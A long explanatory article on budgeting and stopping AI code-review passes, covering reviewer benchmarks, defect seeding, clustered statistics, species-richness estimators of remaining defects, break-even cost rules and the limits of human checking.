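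Adding a second model can make the combined result worse. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), adding another model's findings to those of Claude Haiku 4.5 lowered F1, because the two models found largely the same bugs and the second added false findings of its own. This experiment kept every finding from both models, whereas Zeng and colleagues had a model filter the combined list, which may explain some of the difference in results. In 19 of the 150 samples, none of the five models tested found anything.

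### Benchmarks of known defects

In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from bugs that developers had confirmed and fixed. Human reviewers had caught the bug before merge in 500 of its public tasks and missed it in the other 500, where it was discovered only afterwards. In its top five comments, Claude Opus 5, the best agent, named 79.6% of the bugs caught before merge and 64.2% of those discovered later. Together, the human reviewers and the agent would have caught 82.1% of the bugs. Agents did considerably worse on two large private repositories, where finding bugs more often required knowledge of the wider project.

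Yang and colleagues also tried several ways of spending more effort on a review. The table shows the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, again counting only the top five comments. The costs are averages of the two sets of tasks.

| Setup | Bugs caught before merge | Bugs discovered after merge | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review, default prompt | 65.6% | 49.0% | $1.77 |
| One review, comprehensive prompt | 71.3% | 54.0% | $1.59 |
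| One review, improved by a second agent | 67.1% | 52.0% | $3.62 |
| Three reviews by the same model, merged | 68.0% | 53.6% | $6.31 |
| Five reviews by the same model, merged | 70.4% | 53.6% | $9.77 |
| Three reviews by different models, merged | 66.8% | 52.8% | $6.24 |

The default prompt told the model to report only important findings, while the comprehensive one encouraged it to report more. Changing the prompt helped slightly more than merging five reviews, at about a sixth of the cost. Merging reviews from three different models did no better than merging three from the same model. But the prompt made little difference to Claude Opus 5, which already reported about twice as many findings by default.

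Across all the models, the agents opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs but correctly identified the bug in only 56.2%. In one case, every model accepted a faulty condition because a code comment and the description of the change both stated the condition's intended behavior. Switching between these models would not have exposed that bug, but running the code might have. The agents ran code in only about 8% of their steps.

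Detection rates also depend heavily on the benchmark and the models. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested nine systems on 174 pull requests, and the best detected only about a third of the known defects. The results also show why a team should not evaluate a reviewer by comment quality alone. The judges rated 78.0% of the comments from Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer, as useful, but it detected only 8.1% of the known defects.

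Both benchmarks have one known defect per task, so neither measures how many defects an agent would miss in code that contains several. Results from SWR-Bench suggest the agent could miss most of them. One reviewer's recall was 38% on pull requests with one requested change, but 9% on those with five or more.

### What limits a reviewer

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) examined what determines how much an AI auditor can find. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote short Python functions from specifications. The experiment used 110 that passed the tests the model could see but failed hidden ones, and 150 that passed both. Auditors received the specification, the visible tests and the code. The table counts a function as flagged if at least one pass produced a finding the auditor considered serious enough to block the code.

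| Auditor | Passes | Defective functions flagged | Correct functions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8 | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, one added instruction | 8 | 60.9% | 36.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 32.7% | 10.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| Three auditors pooled | 20 | 48.2% | 36.0% |

A single pass by Terra flagged 10.7% of the defective functions on average, and seven more passes nearly tripled its recall. Terra had not reached its limit, because the eighth pass still added 1.93 percentage points on average. As in fuzzing, this gain can be calculated from the singletons. The eight passes produced 17, and 17/8 is about 2.1 functions, or 1.93% of the 110.

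Adding an instruction to look for what the visible tests did not cover doubled Terra's recall, but also more than doubled the share of correct functions it flagged. Pooling three auditors produced about as many flags on correct code as adding the instruction did, but found fewer of the defective functions. An auditor can flag a defective function without identifying the actual fault. In a smaller test where the model revised its code once after the audit, the instruction did not clearly increase the share of functions that passed the hidden tests.

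Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran with its randomness switched off, so its eight passes were nearly identical, and it classified fewer findings as serious enough to block the code. Its result therefore does not show that it is a poor auditor. Counting findings of any severity, it flagged 59.1% of the defective functions and 34.0% of the correct ones. A team comparing reviewers should look at recall and false alarms together, using the same rule for what counts as a finding.

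Some defects may be hard to find because the specification is unclear. Suppose it describes a function that returns the largest number in a list but does not cover empty lists. If a hidden test requires zero for an empty list and the function raises an error, the auditor cannot know which behaviour is right.

None of the three auditors ever flagged 57 of the 110 defective functions. Two AI models judged that the specifications for 44 of these did not determine the answer the hidden tests expected. This evidence is weak because one of the two models was the AI agent that ran the study, and because an earlier classification had attributed most of the misses to inputs that the visible tests did not cover.

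Dong's follow-up experiment tested the explanation more directly. For 32 of the 44 functions, a model added one clarifying rule to the specification. The auditor then correctly diagnosed nine faults, compared with none when it was given the original specification or one padded with filler text of the same length. In all nine cases, the new rule agreed with the hidden tests. When reviewers disagree about what the code should do, clarifying the specification may therefore help more than another review pass.

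### Estimating the total by planting defects

Defect seeding tests a reviewer on the team's own code. The team adds known defects to a copy, runs the review, and compares how many planted and real defects the reviewer finds. If the reviewer finds the same share of each, then:

total real defects = real defects found × defects planted / planted defects found

Suppose a team plants 20 defects, and the reviewer finds 10 of them along with 15 real ones. The reviewer found half of the planted defects, so the team assumes it also found half of the real ones. The estimate is then 15 × 20 / 10 = 30 real defects, of which 15 are still undiscovered.

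This estimate is rough even if the planted defects are as hard to find as the real ones. If a reviewer finds 10 of 20 planted defects, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is about 27% to 73%. The 15 real defects it found could then be part of a total of about 21 to 55.

The error can be much larger if the planted defects are easier to find than the real ones. If the reviewer finds half of the planted defects but only 15 of 100 real ones, the estimate is still 30 real defects.

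Dong's results suggest that such a gap is possible. Over eight passes, Terra flagged 90 of 92 functions with injected defects, but only 33 of 110 with natural defects. The seeding formula would give an estimate of 33 × 92 / 90, or about 34 defective functions, less than a third of the true number. However, the two sets came from different programming problems, which may explain some or all of the gap.

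Planted defects must also be the same kinds as the real ones. A reviewer that finds every wrong comparison may still miss faults that appear only when two operations run at the same time. Bugs the project has already fixed are probably a better source than bugs a model invents, but they still overrepresent the kinds that people notice. The reviewer must not have access to the later fixes. Yang and colleagues deleted all later project history from their benchmark for this reason.

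Planting defects is more useful for detecting a reviewer's limit than for estimating the total number of defects. Suppose three passes find 9, 1 and 0 new planted defects out of 20, and the yield of real defects also falls to zero. The reviewer has stopped finding anything with half of the planted defects still in the code, so its zero yield is not good evidence that the code is clean. Finding all 20 would be less informative, because the planted defects may have been easy to find.

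### Repeated results from the same file

Planted defects can also help a team compare ways of reviewing, but repeated runs on the same few files can make the evidence look stronger than it is. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) tested several setups on eight source files with planted defects, running each setup three times per file. One pass found the planted defect in 14 of 24 reviews, and a two-pass setup found it in 22. Fisher's exact test, a standard way of comparing two proportions, gave p = 0.017, so a difference at least this large would be unlikely if the setups were equally good.

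But that test treats the 24 reviews as independent, and the three runs on a file usually had the same result. Four setups and eight files gave 32 groups of three runs, and in 21 of them the runs either all found the defect or all missed it. Three runs on one file therefore provide much less information than single runs on three files. Statisticians call such a group of related results a cluster, and a cluster correction accounts for the relationship.

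Kwon's correction compared the two setups file by file. The two-pass setup succeeded in three more runs on one file, two more on another, and one more on each of three others. The setups tied on the remaining three files. If the setups were equally good, each of the five differences could just as easily have favoured the other setup, which gives 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations. In only two of these do all five differences favour the same setup. The corrected p-value is therefore 2/32, or 0.0625, which is above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

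None of the other comparisons of planted-defect detection was significant after the correction either. Eight files are too few to detect a moderate difference, so these results do not show that the setups were equally good. Kwon calculated that a similar experiment would need about 12 to 25 files, depending on how often one setup beats the other.

The two-pass setup's advantage also came mostly from its first pass, which found the defect in 20 reviews, while the second pass added only two. The single-pass setup used the same prompt as that first pass and found the defect in 14 reviews.

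Dong's clarification experiment has the same flaw. Its nine correct diagnoses came from only five programming problems. Treating the diagnoses as independent gives a p-value of 0.004, but counting each problem once gives 0.0625.

A seeding estimate needs similar caution. If a team plants five defects of each of four kinds, and the reviewer finds either all or none of each kind, the team effectively has four independent results rather than 20, so the range of 21 to 55 calculated earlier would be too narrow.

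### When to change the reviewer

Repeating the same review is worthwhile as long as the next pass is likely to find enough new, confirmed defects to justify its cost. In *SWR-Bench*, that could mean about five passes. If the expected yield is low but the reviewer still hasn't found all the planted defects, or the team has other reasons to suspect a blind spot, the team should change something about the review before the next pass.

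The prompt is usually the easiest thing to change. In the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, improving the prompt helped at least as much as combining models, though Terra also flagged correct code more often. If a new prompt does not help, a stronger model is a better choice than one that is merely different. Song's results give little reason to add a weaker model just because another company made it.

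Changing the method can expose defects that the old one could not detect. Another of Dong's experiments used 74 faulty reports of scientific results. A program that traced each number to its source flagged all 49 reports that contained inconsistencies, but none of the 25 in which the same wrong number appeared everywhere. An AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25, usually by working out the result from the code. Rerunning the code and comparing its output with the reports caught 70 of the 74 faults, including most of those the tracing program missed.

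To check whether a change helps, a team can run the old and new reviewers once more each on the same unchanged code and compare the number of new defects confirmed. It should do this on several files, because results from one file may not apply to others. If the new reviewer finds many defects that the old one missed in every pass, the old reviewer's falling yield reflected its own limits. If the new reviewer also finds few, the case for stopping is somewhat stronger, although both may have the same blind spots.

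## Setting a budget: five stopping rules on one example

Stopping rules are easiest to compare on an artifact whose defects are all known. Readers can calculate what each rule would do on the earlier constructed example, which has 20 easy defects and 100 hard ones. On average, five passes find 29.6 of the 120 defects, including 9.35 that appear in exactly one pass (singletons) and 1.40 that appear in exactly two.

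### Where three simple rules stop

A fixed budget of three passes finds about 26 defects and leaves 94. A low-yield rule that stops after the first pass with fewer than three new defects also ends after pass three on average, because the first three passes are expected to find 18.0, 5.2 and 2.6 new defects. A single review may stop earlier or later, since pass two has about a 10% chance of finding fewer than three new defects and pass three has about a 47% chance of finding three or more.

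A no-new-findings rule depends even more on luck. From the fourth pass to the tenth, each pass has a 13% to 19% chance of finding nothing new, so the rule has about a 74% chance of stopping the review by pass ten. The median stop is at pass seven, with about 87 defects left, compared with about 82 after all ten passes. Waiting for two passes in a row with no new findings, as Calboreanu recommends for rounds, cuts the chance of stopping by pass ten to about 15%, but the team then runs many passes that each find fewer than two defects on average.

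These figures assume that the team counts only confirmed defects. Suppose each pass also reports six new false alarms on average, with the number following a Poisson distribution. Fewer than one pass in 400 would then report nothing new, so a team waiting for such a pass would almost never stop.

On real data, a rule of this type did better than the example suggests. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Crowdtesting*, studied a platform that pays online workers to test software. Its managers usually closed a task after a fixed time, such as five days, or a fixed number of workers, such as 400. Wang and colleagues replayed 218 finished tasks under eight other rules. The simplest, which closed a task after about 20 consecutive reports without a new bug, caught 91% of the bugs and saved 49% of the cost in the median task. Three other rules had similar medians, but two of them varied much more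 between tasks. A rule based on the jackknife saved only 6.5%.

The 91% is a share of the bugs workers had reported by the time each task closed, because nobody knew the real total. This measure can overstate how many of the defects were found. In the constructed example, three passes find 87% of what five passes find, but only 21% of all the defects. In 19 of the 218 tasks, discoveries paused and then rose sharply again, and all eight rules were prone to stopping during the pause.

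### Estimating what remains

A rule based on remaining defects needs an estimate of the total. After five passes, the simple jackknife gives about 37. The second-order jackknife, which also uses the number of defects found twice, gives about 42. A third method, Chao's estimator, gives about 55. Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*, describe it as a lower bound on the number of species, or here defects. If T passes find D different defects, with f₁ found once and f₂ found twice, the formula is:

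N = D + (T − 1)/T × f₁² / (2f₂)

For the example, this is 29.6 + 4/5 × 9.35² / (2 × 1.40), or 54.6. Some versions leave out the factor (T − 1)/T and would give about 61.

The formula comes from a case in which all defects are equally easy to find. Let r be the odds of finding a defect in one pass, which is the chance of finding it divided by the chance of missing it, and let f₀ be the number of defects never found. The binomial distribution then gives these expected counts:

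f₁ = T r f₀

f₂ = T(T − 1) r² f₀ / 2

Squaring f₁ and dividing by f₂ removes r, and solving for f₀ gives the last term of Chao's formula. If some defects are harder to find than others, the expected number never found is at least this large, by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality.

Böhme notes that the estimate is unbiased if the unfound defects and the singletons are about equally easy to find. That nearly holds here, because about 99% of the singletons are hard defects. But the estimate also depends on the defects found twice, and 1.02 of the 1.40 defects found twice are easy. If the team could leave the easy defects out of the calculation, the formula would correctly estimate 90.4 unfound hard defects, but a real team cannot tell which defects to leave out.

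The estimates are even worse after fewer passes.

| Passes | Defects left | Jackknife estimate of defects left | Chao estimate of defects left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.8 | 5.2 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 94.3 | 5.1 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 92.3 | 6.0 | 7.3 |
| 5 | 90.4 | 7.5 | 25.0 |
| 6 | 88.6 | 9.1 | 57.3 |

A team that stopped when either method estimated fewer than ten remaining defects would stop after the second pass, with 97 defects left. After that, the estimates rise while the actual number of remaining defects falls, because the easy defects have by then appeared in several passes and no longer mask the hard ones. An estimate that keeps rising is a reason to distrust the earlier, lower figures.

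Chance adds further error to Chao's estimate of the total number of defects. If a team has found 30 defects, nine of them only once, the estimate is 62 if one defect was found exactly twice and 41 if three were.

Unchecked false alarms distort the estimate most. Five passes with six new false alarms each would add 30 false singletons and raise Chao's estimate from 55 to about 500. Biologists have the same problem when genetic sequencing errors look like rare species. *Species richness estimation with high diversity but spurious singletons* (2016) treats the true number of singletons as unknown and predicts it from the other counts, but a code review team can check whether its findings are real.

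### Predicting the next pass

Every estimate of the total is far too low, but the same five passes give a good estimate of the share of detections in pass six that are new. Of their 90 detections, including repeats, 9.35 are singletons, so the Good-Turing estimate is 10.4%. The true share is 10.1%.

The number of singletons per pass predicts the next yield. It has the same average as the latest yield but varies less because it uses data from every pass. After five passes, its standard deviation is about 0.6, compared with 1.4 for the fifth yield. A low-yield rule would therefore be more reliable if it used singletons per pass instead of the latest yield.

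### The break-even rule

Software testers usually stop either when the software has reached a required reliability or when further improvement no longer justifies the cost of testing, according to *Reliability-estimation and stopping-rules for software testing, based on repeated appearances of bugs* (Yang and Chao, 1995). Under the break-even rule, which formalizes the cost argument, the team runs another pass only if the expected value of the defects it will find is greater than the cost of running the pass and checking its findings.

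Suppose a pass costs $20, checking a new finding costs $10, and removing a defect is worth $50 after the cost of the fix. Each pass also produces six new false alarms. If a pass finds y new defects, someone has to check y + 6 findings, so the net gain is:

50y − 20 − 10(y + 6) = 40y − 80

| Pass | New defects | Value | Cost of pass and checking | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.00 | $900 | $260 | $640 |
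| 2 | 5.16 | $258 | $132 | $126 |
| 3 | 2.56 | $128 | $106 | $22 |
| 4 | 2.01 | $101 | $100 | $0 |
| 5 | 1.87 | $94 | $99 | −$5 |

The break-even yield is two new defects, so the team should stop after the third or fourth pass, with more than 90 defects left. The exact number of passes hardly matters, since stopping after one would give up about $149 compared with stopping after four, and running ten would waste about $57.

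Tierney (1983), in *The Hazards of Optimal Proofreading*, gives the same rule for printed text and warns against assuming that all errors are equally easy to find. In the worst case in the paper's table, a reader finds 90% of errors on average, but after four readings 22 times as many remain as would if all were equally easy to find. The table gives the standard deviation of the detection probabilities as 0.05, but its other parameters imply about 0.10. If 0.05 were correct, the factor would be about 3, which is still a large error.

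The expected yield is known only in a constructed example. Ferguson (1994), in *A Poisson Fishing Model*, reports that Rasmussen and Starr (1979) substituted the Good-Turing estimate, and that the results compared well with those of the rule that uses the true probabilities. With that estimate, the team in this example would run one pass too many on average and lose about $5.

The stopping point is sensitive to the costs because the yields change so slowly after the third pass.

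| Change to the example | Break-even yield | Last worthwhile pass | Defects left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.00 | 4 | 92 |
| AI passes are free | 1.50 | 15 | 74 |
| Three false alarms per pass | 1.25 | 24 | 62 |
| Checking a finding costs $20 | 4.67 | 2 | 97 |
| Removing a defect is worth $20 | 8.00 | 1 | 102 |
| Removing a defect is worth $100 | 0.89 | 41 | 44 |

Halving the false alarms justifies more passes than making the AI free. But many of the extra passes are barely worthwhile. With free AI, passes five to fifteen would together gain only about $76.

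### One rare and costly defect

A single defect can cost far more than the $50 average. Suppose one of the hard defects is a security flaw that would cost $10,000 after release. The fifth pass has a 1.8% chance of being the first to find it, so that pass has an expected gain of almost $180 instead of an expected loss of $5. Even if there is only a 5% chance that the artifact contains such a flaw in addition to the other defects, passes five and six are still worth running.

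Repetition is still a poor way to find the flaw. With a 2% chance per pass, the team would need 228 passes for a 99% chance of finding it. Those passes would cost more than $18,000, not counting the checks on real defects. The textbook *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017) recommends against simply repeating a test for a rare bug and suggests designing a targeted test that fails much more often. If a security test had a 50% chance of exposing the flaw each time, seven runs would give a 99% chance of finding it.

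Severity also affects when the break-even rule is valid. Ferguson shows that stopping at the first unprofitable step is optimal if the expected gain can only fall from then on. If costly defects are harder to find, the average value of finding a new defect may rise during the review, and a profitable pass could follow an unprofitable one. A team should therefore estimate the value of serious and minor defects separately. Tierney similarly suggests separating errors by how easy they are to find.

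### What a fixed budget achieves

A fixed budget limits the total cost only if it covers checking the findings as well as running the AI passes. In the example, three passes cost $60 to run, but checking their findings costs about $437.

A budget also prevents the review from ending just because one pass happened to find nothing, but only if the team commits to running every pass. If the team can stop at the first clean pass, a five-pass limit is a no-new-findings rule with a cap.

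Finally, equal budgets make results comparable. If the same reviewer makes three passes over each of two programs and finds 26 defects in one and 12 in the other, then apart from chance, the difference probably comes from the code. If one review stopped after three passes and the other after nine, the counts would also depend on the number of passes.

In a special case that Ferguson considers, a fixed budget is the best possible rule. The number of defects follows a Poisson distribution with a known average, and the chances of detection are also known. Suppose the average is 20 and a pass has a 50% chance of finding each defect. The team should expect 10 to remain whether the pass found 5 or 15, so the result gives no reason to change the plan.

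Real teams rarely know the average this precisely. Suppose they still expect 20 defects, but their uncertainty about that average follows a gamma distribution with a standard deviation of 10. After finding 5 defects they should expect about 6 more, and after finding 15 they should expect about 14. A high yield is then evidence of a worse artifact and a good reason to allow an extension.

Completing a budget of passes is not evidence of the artifact's quality. Three passes would leave 94 defects in the example, and the same budget could be completed on flawless code. At most, the team can draw conclusions about defects that the reviewer finds easily. A defect with a 50% chance of detection in each pass has only a 3% chance of being missed by five independent passes, while one with a 2% chance of detection has a 90% chance of being missed. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities,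 with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) develops stopping rules from this idea. Sampling continues until one can conclude, at a chosen confidence level, that no unseen species is more common than a set limit. Such a rule could limit how many easy defects a team misses, but not how many hard ones.

### Setting and extending the budget

Teams can sensibly base budgets by risk on the value of removing a defect. In the example, a value of $20 justifies one pass and $50 justifies three or four. At $100 the formula allows 41 passes, but a team should try a different reviewer or method long before then. If removing a defect is worth less than the $10 it costs to check a finding, no AI review is worthwhile at these prices.

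Practitioners also use risk to decide which changes a person must review. Agarwal and colleagues found disagreement about whether review policies cause delays. They propose that policies reduce delays if they require human approval only for important changes, but increase them if they require it for every change. Nobody has yet tested this hypothesis, but review budgets could follow the same division, with one pass for a display label and more for a payment system.

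The team should agree on the conditions for an extension before it sees any results. It could, for instance, allow a single extension of two passes if singletons per pass exceed the break-even yield after three passes or if the third pass finds a serious defect. This section's example would qualify on average, with 2.56 singletons per pass. Extending would be a mistake in that case, but the two extra passes would lose only about $5 in total.

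It also helps to know how much more passes would cost. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes iSENSE, a tool that closes a task once the task meets the manager's criteria. It can also estimate the cost of finding, for example, another 5% of the bugs. That percentage depends on an estimate of the total number of bugs, which can be badly wrong, but the cost per new defect does not. After three passes in the example, three more would find about 5.7 defects for $297, or $52 each, slightly more than they are worth.

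### Human checking as the limit

The first pass in the example reports 18 defects and six false alarms, which take four hours to check if each finding takes ten minutes. A second pass costs only another $20 but adds almost two hours of checking. A team with only four hours available should therefore stop after one pass, even though the break-even rule allows four passes. When checking time is this scarce, the budget should be set in hours or findings.

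In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers said they check whether AI comments on the pull requests they review are valid. The survey does not show how carefully they check, or whether they could keep up with more comments.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief wanted AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before.

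The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality, but they caution that this measure misses many defects. They recommend planning review capacity as carefully as coding capacity, including monitoring the code that people no longer read and deciding in advance which changes may skip human review.

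Reviewers may also become less critical with experience. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from AI agents. With reviews ordered by each reviewer's experience, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth to 42.4% in the latest. Comments on specific lines fell by 22%. In the same projects, approval of pull requests written by people fell.

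The 14.5 points probably overstate how much individual reviewers changed, because the latest reviews may come disproportionately from the most active people. Yu and colleagues compared each person's earlier and later reviews and found that the average approval rate rose about 6 points. They did not measure code quality directly, so some of the rise could be a reasonable response to better code. They favour habituation as the explanation because comments fell, but people would also write fewer comments if the code had fewer faults.

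Agarwal and colleagues found a trend in the other direction. In their sample, the share of merged agent pull requests that no person had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026. Both results can be true, since more changes can receive a human review while each review becomes less thorough.

These studies cover people reviewing AI-written code, but people who check AI findings could have the same problem. A checker who accepted everything would count 8.6 new defects in the third pass instead of 2.6, and the apparent gain would be $322 instead of $22. Every later pass would look profitable too, so the break-even rule would never end the review. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having someone else inspect long runs of approvals. A team could apply both measures to the people who check its AI findings, and postpone further passes while findings remain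 unchecked.

### What to record at the stop

A record made when the review ends lets others interpret the result and helps the team set its next budget. It should include:

- the exact version of the artifact, and the model, prompt and settings of the reviewer
- the planned budget, any extension and its reason, and the number of passes completed
- the new defects, repeats and false alarms in each pass, with serious defects counted separately
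- the number of singletons
- the findings that nobody has checked and the defects that nobody has fixed
- the cost of the AI passes and the hours spent on checking
- the rule that ended the review

For the constructed example, the entry might read: "We planned and completed three passes. We checked 44 findings, confirmed 26 and rejected 18. The last pass found three new defects. We stopped because we had reached the budget, and we don't know how many defects remain."
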